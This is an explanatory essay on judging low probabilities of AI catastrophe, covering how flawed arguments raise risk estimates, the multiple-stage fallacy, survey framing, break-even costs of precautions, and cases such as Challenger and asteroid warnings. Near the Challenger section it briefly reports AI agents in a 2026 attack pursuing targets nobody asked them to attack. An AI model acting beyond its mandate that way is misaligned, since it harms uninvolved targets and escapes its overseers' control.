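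The order in which someone talks to others can distort their final estimate. Someone who starts at 10% and splits the difference with a person at 20%, then with one at 0.12%, ends at about 7.6%. Meeting them in the opposite order gives about 12.5%. The average of the three original estimates is about 10%, but nobody can calculate it unless people remember and report where they started.

A group can also become less accurate when its members defer to each other instead of reporting their own estimates. A reader's comment on *In defence of epistemic modesty* describes simulations of people guessing a cow's weight one after another, each mixing their own observation with the average of the guesses so far. The more they deferred, the more slowly the crowd approached the truth, because the first few people's errors carried over into later guesses. If everyone after the first person gives 90% weight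 to the running average, the average of 100 guesses is only about one and a half times as accurate as a single guess, compared with ten times if the guesses are independent.

The second number is still worth reporting, because it is the one a person should act on. A well-informed adviser who publishes only the 0.12% figure may lead a government to think they would bet at those odds, when they privately allow for a much higher risk. The same confusion affects surveys that ask for a single p(doom). Some respondents may give their own reading and others a figure already adjusted towards their colleagues' estimates, and the median then mixes the two.

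## How far to trust a very low probability estimate

A sceptic who reaches 0.12% by her own reading of the arguments should also ask how likely that reading is to be wrong. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) give a formula that accounts for this kind of error. They consider scientific reports that put the chance of a disaster at one in a billion or less. They argue that such a figure is the chance of the disaster *if the report's argument is sound*, and that the actual chance may be a thousand times higher.

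### The chance that the argument is wrong

Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the argument is sound. If *X* happens, it happens either with *A* true or with *A* false, so its probability is the sum of those two cases:

$$P(X) = P(X \text{ and } A) + P(X \text{ and not } A)$$

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Therefore

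$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

The expert's calculation supplies only $P(X \mid A)$. Suppose it is one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument looks very solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that even if it is flawed the catastrophe has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Then

$$P(X) = 10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}$$

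The total probability of the catastrophe is just over one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the second term, which covers the case where the argument is mistaken. If the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the argument would be about a thousand times more likely to be the explanation than one-in-a-billion bad luck.

The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Some retractions are for fraud, but many flawed papers are never retracted.

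The correction matters only when the reported figure is very low. An estimate of 10% would hardly change.

### Theory, model and calculation

To judge how reliable an argument is, Ord and colleagues divide it into a theory, a model and a calculation. The theory is the general background science, the model is a simplified picture of the particular case, and the calculation works out what the model implies. All three have to be good enough for the purpose:

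$$P(A) = P(\text{theory}) \times P(\text{model} \mid \text{theory}) \times P(\text{calculation})$$

Theories, models and calculations have each failed in the past. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15. They knew the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Fallout from the explosion killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because of a calculation error. One piece of software used imperial units, and another expected metric ones.

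### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues tested their method on the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, shortly before it opened. Critics feared that its collisions might create a black hole or strangelets, which are hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole planet into more strangelets.

Physicists had already considered strangelets for an earlier American accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. They put the risk below 2 in a billion for each year of operation, mainly because cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error, more than a million times the reported risk.

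In 2005, five years after the accelerator began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the safety case. The Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, since people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. But when they corrected the argument, they estimated the risk at less than one in a trillion per year. The episode supports Ord and colleagues' claim that experts miss flaws in important safety arguments, but it also shows that finding a flaw doesn't necessarily mean there is any danger.

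Ord and colleagues calculated how safe the new collider had to be to keep the expected number of deaths below 1,000. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good argument for a figure that low and called for more analysis. CERN went ahead and no disaster followed, but we can't learn much from that, for the reason Tegmark and Bostrom gave.

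### An argument that superintelligence is impossible

Suppose somebody offers an argument that superintelligence is impossible, and you think it is 90% likely to be sound. If you learned that it was unsound, you would give a 20% chance that somebody will build superintelligence this century. Your credence should be

$$0 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 2\%$$

An argument for impossibility has therefore justified only "unlikely". The next table shows the results for other figures.

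| Chance that the argument is sound | Credence if the chance would otherwise be 1% | If 20% | If 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 10% | 25% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 2% | 5% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.05% |

To get from 20% to below one in a million, you would have to be more than 99.9995% sure of the argument. (The formula has the same form as the linear pool, with the argument's reliability in place of the weight on one group.) The 2% is only the chance that superintelligence gets built, so the chance that it causes a catastrophe must be lower.

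It is doubtful that any real argument deserves 90% confidence. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose, for example, base an argument on Gödel's theorem. The theorem is as secure as any theory can be, and mathematicians have checked its proof many times. But the argument's model is weak, because it assumes that human mathematicians escape a limit that applies to every machine. Anyone who gives that assumption a 50% chance of being true can't give the whole argument more than 50%. Yann LeCun's formula for how errors accumulate also combines correct arithmetic with a doubtful model.

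### Does this inflate every scare story?

The second term of the formula is largely guesswork. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea how likely a disaster would be if the collider's safety argument failed. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes a similar problem in combining forecasts, where a forecaster who gives a high probability only because they lack evidence can outweigh a better-informed one who gives a low probability. In the collider case, the guess in the second term determines the answer, even though the physicists' knowledge went into the first.

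Leaving out the second term is also a guess, because it sets the term to zero. But the result can't be more precise than its inputs, and "about one in a million" here could easily mean one in a hundred thousand or one in a hundred million. Ord and colleagues apply the same caution to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and readers should accept the one-in-a-billion figure, the estimate is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the original.

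A more serious objection is that the method applies to any imagined catastrophe. Nobody can prove, for example, that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of doing so, which makes *not* dropping it just as likely to be fatal. The two risks cancel out, so they give no reason to choose either action.

Doubt about the argument for a low probability should raise the estimate only if there is some positive reason to expect the event even if the argument is wrong. For example, a lottery ticket may have a 1 in 10 million chance of winning. The argument for that figure could be wrong, since somebody may have rigged the draw, but your chance is still about 1 in 10 million unless you have a reason to think they rigged it in your favour. There are positive reasons to expect superintelligence, including the existence of brains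 and the recent progress of AI, but none to expect the Moon to explode soon. Anyone who gave a one in a million chance to each of a million different disasters next year would also have to expect about one of them to happen, so most imagined disasters must be far less likely than that.

Ord and colleagues also argue that a low estimate can be made trustworthy even though any argument for it might be flawed, because a second, independent argument helps a great deal. If each of two independent arguments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, both fail only once in a million. They praise a 2008 analysis of the black-hole risk for combining arguments in this way. Several physical theories imply that small black holes would evaporate at once. If those theories are wrong, the collider's black holes would still have to lose their electric charge to pose a danger that those made by cosmic rays do not,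 and they probably could not lose it. If that is wrong as well, any black holes able to swallow the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Two independent arguments that superintelligence is impossible, each 90% likely to be sound, would reduce the 2% to 0.2%. The best sceptical arguments don't combine like this, because most of them don't claim that superintelligence is impossible. David Thorstad argues that research gets harder, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that institutions adapt slowly, but these are mainly reasons to expect slower progress. Arguments that share an assumption, such as that future AI will resemble today's language models, would also fail together if that assumption were wrong.

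### High estimates and long chains of reasoning

Ord and colleagues note that the same formula also lowers estimates that are close to 100%. Suppose an argument implies a 99% chance of catastrophe and is 90% likely to be sound, and that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if the argument is unsound. The overall credence in catastrophe is then about 91%. That leaves about a 9% chance of escaping it, compared with the 1% the argument implied.

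Some high estimates also come from unusual groups of people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey of people at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Among the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event, the median estimate afterwards was a 70% chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most, and they gave this figure after a talk about the book.

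A common way to check a high estimate is to break it into steps and multiply. Six steps at 80% each give

$$0.8^6 \approx 26\%$$

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) contains the best-known estimate of this kind, which rests on six premises. The first is that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI that can plan and can outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. The last two are that some of these systems will permanently disempower humanity and that this would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith originally gave the six premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%, and later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

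Sceptics conclude from such calculations that long chains of reasoning deserve distrust. Someone may give each of six steps an 80% chance of being true and still reach a conclusion that is probably false. Each step also adds another chance of the kind of mistake that Ord and colleagues looked for in the physicists' 30 steps.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replies that multiplying the probabilities of many stages can make almost anything look improbable, and calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". His main example is Nate Silver's 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination (discussed in Kaufman 2016, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*). Silver gave Trump about even odds of surviving each of six stages, or about 2% overall, but Trump won.

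Yudkowsky thinks people who make such lists tend to go wrong in three ways. They don't allow enough for what success at one stage would reveal about the next. A Trump who had survived four stages would clearly be a stronger candidate than he had seemed in 2015, so his chance at the fifth should have been well above 50%. Suppose, similarly, that AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and that each of six steps towards disaster has a 95% chance if it is hard and a 65% chance if it is easy. Each step considered alone has an 80% chance, but the chance of all six is

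$$0.5 \times 0.95^6 + 0.5 \times 0.65^6 \approx 41\%$$

People also forget that an outcome may happen without going through every stage. Carlsmith accepts this and describes estimates based on the six premises as lower bounds. Finally, people avoid numbers close to 100%, so the overall probability falls whenever somebody adds another premise. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that when prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination in late March 2016, they must have implied something like 80% for winning enough delegates and 90% for getting through the convention if he did. A cautious forecaster might have thought both figures overconfident.

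These are real errors, but one famous failure doesn't show that the method is usually biased. Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, and people rarely discuss the long lists of stages that correctly predicted failure. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that the opposite error is just as easy to make. Someone who lists ten independent routes to disaster and gives each a 5% chance gets a total of 40%. If the true chance of each is 1%, the total should be under 10%.

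Listing the steps to survival instead of the steps to disaster can reverse the answer. If disaster requires six things to go wrong, each with an 80% chance, its probability is 26%. If survival requires six things to go right, each with an 80% chance, the probability of disaster is 74%. Anyone who uses one list should also try the other and estimate the total directly. If the answers differ, at least one of the step estimates is wrong.

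*Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) reports that seeing the separate routes to an outcome can also mislead people. They judge the outcome less likely after learning the small probability of every route, even though those probabilities add up. A small group who gave extremely low answers accounted for much of the effect in the original experiments.

### Five per cent, or 1 in 15 million?

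The way somebody asks for a probability can matter far more than any of these errors. The most striking evidence comes from surveys of the public that accompanied the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and appear in its 2023 report, *Forecasting Existential Risks*, by Ezra Karger and colleagues.

Researchers asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100 and of extinction caused by AI. The median answers were 5% and 2%. The researchers then gave the same group examples of unlikely events, such as dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to fill in the number in "1 in X". The median for extinction was now 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000, and the median for extinction caused by AI was 1 in 30 million.

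The new question changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so nobody can tell which mattered more. The examples clearly had some influence. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris (2024) that when the researchers removed the least likely examples, several people chose the least likely one left. They may have meant only that extinction is as unlikely as anything on the list. Asking for percentages can instead make estimates too high. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

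Neither set of answers looks reliable. People tend to overestimate rare events and avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, according to *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, which is a reason to think 5% is too high. But 1 in 15 million by 2100 seems too low. It is roughly one in a billion a year, about the figure Ord and colleagues give for a large asteroid impact, which would leave almost nothing for nuclear war, pandemics and AI. The respondents were more consistent about AI's share of the danger. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes when they answered in percentages, and 50% when they answered in odds. They seem to have had a rough idea of which dangers were worse but no stable idea of how large any of them was.

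Whether experts would be equally inconsistent matters a great deal, but by September 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute had not tried the odds question on experts or superforecasters. Both groups are probably less suggestible, since most superforecasters are used to small probabilities and many experts already had an opinion. But even a thousandfold fall would turn the 3% that the tournament's experts gave for extinction from AI into 1 in 33,000. In their large survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues asked about extinction or disempowerment in three ways, and the share of respondents who gave more than a 10% chance varied only from 41% to 51%. This offers little reassurance, because all three questions asked for percentages.

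Asking for odds does not fully solve the problem. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers sometimes take a 1 in 700 risk to be larger than a 1 in 500 risk because 700 is the bigger number, and it recommends giving the same figure in several formats. A survey could similarly ask each person both ways, show them any contradiction and let them decide which answer they meant.

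### Ranges instead of single numbers

If people can honestly answer both 5% and 1 in 15 million, a single number may make their opinions look more definite than they are. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes asking, in addition to the usual question, how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

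Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. One of the six sides is known to have a star, so the evidence for rolling a star amounts to 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Two sides are known to have no star, so the most that the evidence allows is 4/6, which he calls Plausibility. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance, which doesn't show in the single estimate of 1/3 that you might make from the sides you have seen.

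An expert's view then consists of three numbers that add up to 1: certainty of catastrophe *C*, certainty of no catastrophe *N*, and ignorance *I*. Belief is *C*, Plausibility is *C* + *I*, and the ordinary probability is

$$p = \frac{C}{C+N}$$

An expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe might have *C* = 0.25, *N* = 0.75 and no ignorance, or *C* = 0.001, *N* = 0.003 and almost total ignorance. Plausibility is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second. Lohn shows that the sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 collaboration, whose initial estimates differed by a factor of 250, could in theory have had the same Belief in catastrophe and disagreed only about the evidence against it. Nobody asked them whether this was the case.

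The proposal has drawbacks, several of which Lohn admits. When experts conflict, Belief and Plausibility are not always the limits of a range of probabilities, although they look like they are. People also have much less practice at estimating them than at estimating probabilities. Analysts can combine experts' answers using several rules, and the results depend heavily on how they interpret those answers. For example, if two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and the rest of each expert's view is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe, it is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule.

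A range such as "between 0.1% and 10%" is easier to understand but less useful for decisions. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a major hurricane. A 0.1% chance may not be worth preparing for, a 1% chance could justify a lot of preparation, and a 10% chance could mean evacuating the city, so a mayor given only the range can't tell how much to prepare. Vague forecasts are also harder to score, and a forecaster can avoid being wrong by giving a wide enough range. In a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, rounding people's numbers into broad categories made their forecasts less accurate, according to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017). Those questions had answers within about a year, and the result may not hold for human extinction, where nobody knows whether the extra precision contains any information.

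Giving a best guess with a range avoids most of these losses. "About 2%, though 0.1% or 10% would not astonish me" gives the mayor a number to act on and a warning that new evidence could change it. Karger also suggests using the range to work through a decision twice, once with the superforecasters' figure and once with the experts'. If both lead to the same choice, the people making it don't need to settle which group is right.

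## When a low probability justifies serious planning

To work through a decision with both the superforecasters' figure and the experts', people need a rule for how high a probability has to be before a precaution is worth its cost. Let *p* be the probability of the disaster, *r* the share of that risk the precaution removes, *L* the loss if the disaster happens, and *C* the cost of the precaution. Without the precaution, the expected loss is *pL*. The precaution lowers the probability to *p*(1 − *r*), which reduces the expected loss by *prL*. It is therefore worth taking when

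$$p \times r \times L > C$$

Dividing both sides by *rL* gives the break-even probability, above which the precaution is worth its cost:

$$p^* = \frac{C}{rL}$$

### A billion dollars against extinction

The formula needs a value for *L*, and so a value for a human life. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* explains how US agencies arrive at one. The agencies study how much people pay to slightly reduce their own risk of dying, or how much extra pay they demand for dangerous work. If people will pay $1,000 on average to reduce that risk by 1 in 10,000, 10,000 of them would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million per life.

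Suppose that extinction would kill 8 billion people, that each life counts for $10 million, and that a $1 billion programme would remove 1% of the risk. The break-even probability is

$$p^* = \frac{10^9}{0.01 \times 8 \times 10^9 \times 10^7} = \frac{1}{800{,}000}$$

The loss in this calculation is $80 quadrillion, hundreds of times what the world produces in a year. Nobody could pay that much, but the figure only scales up what people pay to avoid small risks, and 1 in 800,000 is a small risk for each person. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

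| Change | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 800,000 |
| Each life counts for $1 million | 1 in 80,000 |
| Only the 330 million people in the United States count | 1 in 33,000 |
| The programme costs $1 billion every year until 2100 | 1 in 11,000 |
| The programme removes a thousand times less of the risk | 1 in 800 |
| The programme is as likely to add 1% to the risk as to remove 1% | None is high enough |

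Uncertainty about *r* matters most, because nobody knows it to within a factor of a thousand. If the break-even probability were 1 in 800, or 0.125%, the programme would be well worth funding at the 20% given by the median concerned participant in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, but just short of worthwhile at the median sceptic's 0.12%. If *r* were a million times smaller than in the original example, the programme would not be worth a billion dollars even if disaster were certain.

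A precaution can also increase the risk. Safety research, for example, might teach developers how to build more powerful systems. If a programme has a 60% chance of removing 1% of the risk and a 40% chance of adding 1%, it removes 0.2% of the risk on average, and the break-even probability rises to 1 in 160,000. If the programme were more likely to add that 1% than to remove it, a higher p(doom) would be a reason against it.

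None of these calculations includes future generations. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments don't need to count them to justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They describe ten years of American measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, which would cost less than $400 billion, including up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. They assume that the measures would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by a tenth of a percentage point. Even when they count only American lives, at $7 million each, and heavily discount the benefit because it comes later, they value it at $646 billion. On assumptions they find more reasonable, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

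The assumed risk reduction of a tenth of a percentage point is the weakest part of this argument. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining an enormous number of worlds like ours and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them, but this mostly restates the assumption. They also start from a high estimate of the danger, about 1.85% per decade from all three sources, so the measures have to remove about 5% of it. For someone who thinks the danger is ten times smaller, the same measures would have to remove a third of it to break even on the cautious figures.

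Still, many people who think an AI catastrophe unlikely accept the general point. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues quote one sceptic as writing, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another called the risk "low at a glance but far too high considering the stakes". A third objected to calling the other side "risk-concerned" because he was concerned too. The researchers selected these few remarks, which don't establish which precautions would work. But they show that someone can reject the concerned group's probabilities and still want governments to take the danger seriously.

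### Big bang, low bar

Under the break-even formula, a loss ten times larger justifies the same precaution at a tenth of the probability. The philosopher Huw Price (2023) thinks people overlook this because it lacks a slogan as memorable as "correlation is not causation", and he suggests his title, *Big Bang, Low Bar*. He had the dismissive editorial in *Nature* in mind, but thinks the mistake is common.

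Price also argues that the two sides of the debate bear unequal burdens of proof. He borrows an argument from the philosopher Heather Douglas about the consequences of different errors. An emergency room admits many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one would be much worse. A criminal court accepts that some guilty people will go free, because convicting an innocent person is worse. Wrongly dismissing an existential risk would be worse than either mistake, so Price thinks that anyone who wants to set the risk aside, even an expert, needs an exceptionally strong case.

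This is persuasive when the proposal is to study the danger, but less so when the proposal is to ban something. Severe restrictions on AI would do a lot of harm if the danger turned out not to exist, so their advocates are in a similar position to the prosecution in a trial, which bears the burden of proof because it is asking the court to punish somebody. The slogan covers *p* and *L* but leaves out *r* and *C*.

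Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of serious accidents, about one in every 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths, close to the limit of 1,000 that Ord and colleagues used for the Large Hadron Collider. This standard is for people who impose a risk on everyone else, and is not a guide to how much a government should spend on reducing a risk that already exists.

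### Two estimates for the space shuttle

A failed rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Feynman pointed out that management's estimate implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

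The difference between the engineers' and management's estimates of the risk was large enough to reverse a decision. Suppose that losing the shuttle and its crew would have cost $2 billion, and that waiting for warmer weather would have cost $1 million and halved the risk. By the engineers' estimate, waiting would have reduced the expected loss by $10 million. By management's, it would have reduced the expected loss by only $10,000, and launching in the cold would have been the sensible choice.

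Management had little basis for its figure. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, about 1 in 25, and Feynman thought 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs. NASA officials set this record aside, arguing that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. Two of the shuttles' 135 missions ended in disaster, about 1 in 68.

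Price uses Challenger to answer critics who say that nobody has objective probabilities for AI. He says that nobody had run large trials of the shuttle either, and that people who manage risks often have to rely on rough estimates from experts. But Price understates the difference between the cases, because Feynman could consult records of thousands of rocket flights, and no comparable record exists for superintelligence.

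A better parallel is NASA's response to early warnings before the Challenger disaster. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a seal by a third of its radius. In a test, a seal had failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman replied that a bridge has no safety factor if a normal load cracks a beam a third of the way through, because the beam was never supposed to crack. By the same reasoning, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a warning. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that AI agents in that attack went after targets nobody had asked them to attack. Yann LeCun may be right that better containment would have prevented it, but the seal erosion was also a warning, even though better seals would have saved Challenger.

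### How governments respond to asteroids

Governments already plan for asteroid impacts, an unlikely catastrophe, by matching their response to the probability of impact. SMPAG, a group of space agencies that plans missions against asteroids, set international thresholds for action in *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018). The National Science and Technology Council's *Report on Near-Earth Object Impact Threat Emergency Protocols* (2021) adds U.S. thresholds for launching spacecraft.

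| Response | Chance of impact | Other main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Issue a warning | Over 1% | Wider than 10 metres |
| Start planning possible space missions | Over 1% | Wider than 50 metres, impact within 50 years |
| Consider sending a spacecraft to inspect it (US) | Over 1% | The same, with enough time to get there |
| Start emergency planning on the ground | Over 10% | Wider than 20 metres, impact within 20 years |
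| Consider pushing it off course or breaking it up (US) | Over 10% | Impact within 50 years, and heavy loss of life or economic damage in the US |

SMPAG calls the 1% threshold for warnings a compromise between alarming people too much and warning them too late. The American report sets a lower threshold for inspecting an asteroid than for deflecting it, because an inspection would help determine whether deflection was necessary and would have scientific value anyway. The report recommends deflection only if it is technically feasible, is much more likely to reduce the chance of impact than to increase it, and would be substantially less likely to succeed if delayed until a better forecast was available. These tests cover *r*, the danger of backfiring and the value of delay. Cost also matters. A deflection mission would cost roughly $400 million to $800 million, while the 20-metre object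 that exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia in 2013 did about $33 million of damage, so a similar object would not qualify for deflection.

The system had its most serious test in 2025. On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile found an asteroid about 60 metres across, named 2024 YR4. Astronomers first gave it about a 0.05% chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032. By 29 January the chance had risen to 1.3%, and the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) issued its official warning, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025). The chance peaked at 3.1% on 18 February and fell below 1% two days later, according to Borzych's *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025). IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025), issued on 24 February, gave 0.004%.

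Each observation narrowed the region where the asteroid might be in 2032. While that region still included the Earth, the Earth took up a growing share of it, so the estimated chance of impact rose. The estimate fell suddenly when the region became too narrow to include the Earth. Neither change meant that anyone had made a mistake. At least 63 observatories and other instruments contributed observations, and the chance never reached the 10% needed to consider deflection. The false alarm mostly used telescope time and caused some public worry.

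No instrument can measure how close the world is to an AI catastrophe, so observations can't move the probability close to 0% or 100% within weeks, as they can for an asteroid. The 1% threshold doesn't transfer to AI either. A 60-metre asteroid could wreck a city, but extinction would kill everyone, so a precaution with the same cost and effectiveness would break even at a far lower probability. Even for asteroids, the official thresholds, read literally, conflict with Price's principle, because they require the same 1% probability for an object that could end civilisation as for one 50 metres across.

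### Money, ignorance and timing

Money and attention spent on superintelligence can't be spent on anything else. The worked example's $10 million per life fits a choice between AI safety and American road safety, but some precautions save lives for far less money. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimated in 2021 that $5,000 spent on malaria nets could save a life. If the billion dollars would otherwise buy nets, each life it saves from extinction should be valued at only $5,000, and the break-even probability rises from 1 in 800,000 to 1 in 400. A donor who accepts the median sceptic's 0.12% should then buy nets, while one who puts the probability at 1% should fund the AI programme, provided it removes 1% of the risk. This objection is strong for charities but weaker for governments, which seldom spend their domestic safety budgets on malaria nets.

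A second objection is that nobody knows what would work. That is a good reason not to buy an expensive precaution, but it can be a reason to fund research. Suppose a $100 million research project has a 1 in 10 chance of finding a way to remove 1% of the risk for $1 billion. The project is worth funding if the chance of extinction is above 1 in 400,000. NASA paid for this kind of research in September 2022, when it crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid's small moon and shortened the moon's orbit by about half an hour. The asteroid posed no threat, but engineers learned much from the test about whether deflection could work.

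Other critics think planning is premature. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, dismisses the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause as too early, according to Ball. Amodei compares studying the alignment of the models of that time to experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology. By September 2026 he was calling for a slowdown himself, partly because AI had started helping to build its successors.

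Whether to wait depends mainly on what the precaution costs. Suppose a precaution would remove 1% of the risk if taken now but only 0.8% if taken in five years, and that in nine cases out of ten those five years would show it was unnecessary. Waiting is then better only if the chance of extinction is below about 1 in 180,000 for a precaution costing $1 billion, or below about 1 in 180 for one costing $1 trillion. So people who give extinction a 0.1% chance can sensibly fund research now and postpone the most expensive restrictions until they know more.

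Some preparations also take a long time. A spacecraft to inspect an asteroid takes at least three years to build, so a government that waits for certainty may not have one in time. Similarly, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 for tools to slow AI if needed (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Creating such tools would not commit anyone to using them.

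### Delayed benefits and protected incumbents

Delaying AI can lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it, and he expects AI to speed up such cures. About 170,000 people die every day. If the next generation of AI would prevent 1% of those deaths, delaying it by 60 days would result in about 100,000 more deaths, a loss of $1 trillion if each life is valued at $10 million. A delay that removed 1% of the extinction risk would then break even if the probability of extinction were about 1 in 800, the same threshold as for the original programme if it were a thousand times less effective.

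That is a serious cost, but it depends on how the delay works. Amodei has proposed a wait before a company may use a new model to develop the next one, and doctors could still use the new model during that wait. The cost would come from the delay to later models, and it would grow if every generation had to wait.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, objects that safety rules would protect large companies. He called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). His argument is about fixed costs. If a safety audit costs $10 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends a thousandth of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $5 million can't afford it. Sacks also says such rules would not work for the many small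 custom models that businesses are building.

Anthropic's motives don't affect the probability of disaster, but Sacks is right that reduced competition belongs in *C*. Lawmakers could exempt small developers, which would lower *C* but might also lower *r*. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that people can download and alter. Basing the exemption on a model's capabilities rather than its developer's size would avoid some of this problem, though somebody would still have to test the model.

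According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks prefers product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause, to government approval. Under liability, officials don't have to predict which models are dangerous, and companies have a reason to prevent ordinary accidents. But liability works poorly for the largest accidents. A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so it has little financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost ten times its value or a thousand times, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue.

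### Rules that rely less on probability

All these calculations require a value for *p*, but estimates of *p* differ by a factor of more than a hundred, so some people would prefer a rule that doesn't use it. The simplest is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If the worst outcome of building superintelligence is extinction and the worst outcome of not building it is slower progress, maximin rules out building it, whether the chance of extinction is 20% or 1 in 10²⁰.

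Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, can lead to bad decisions. In a 1975 example from the economist John Harsanyi, someone with a dull job in New York is offered a much better one in Chicago but would have to fly there. Because the plane might crash, maximin requires turning the job down. The rule also fails when every option could end equally badly. Superintelligence might cause extinction, but so might a pandemic that superintelligence could have prevented, so maximin doesn't favor either option.

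The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that maximin is reasonable only when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face other options that could realistically lead to an unacceptable outcome. AI arguably meets the first and third conditions, but it fails the second for anyone who, like Amodei, expects it to bring cures for most major diseases.

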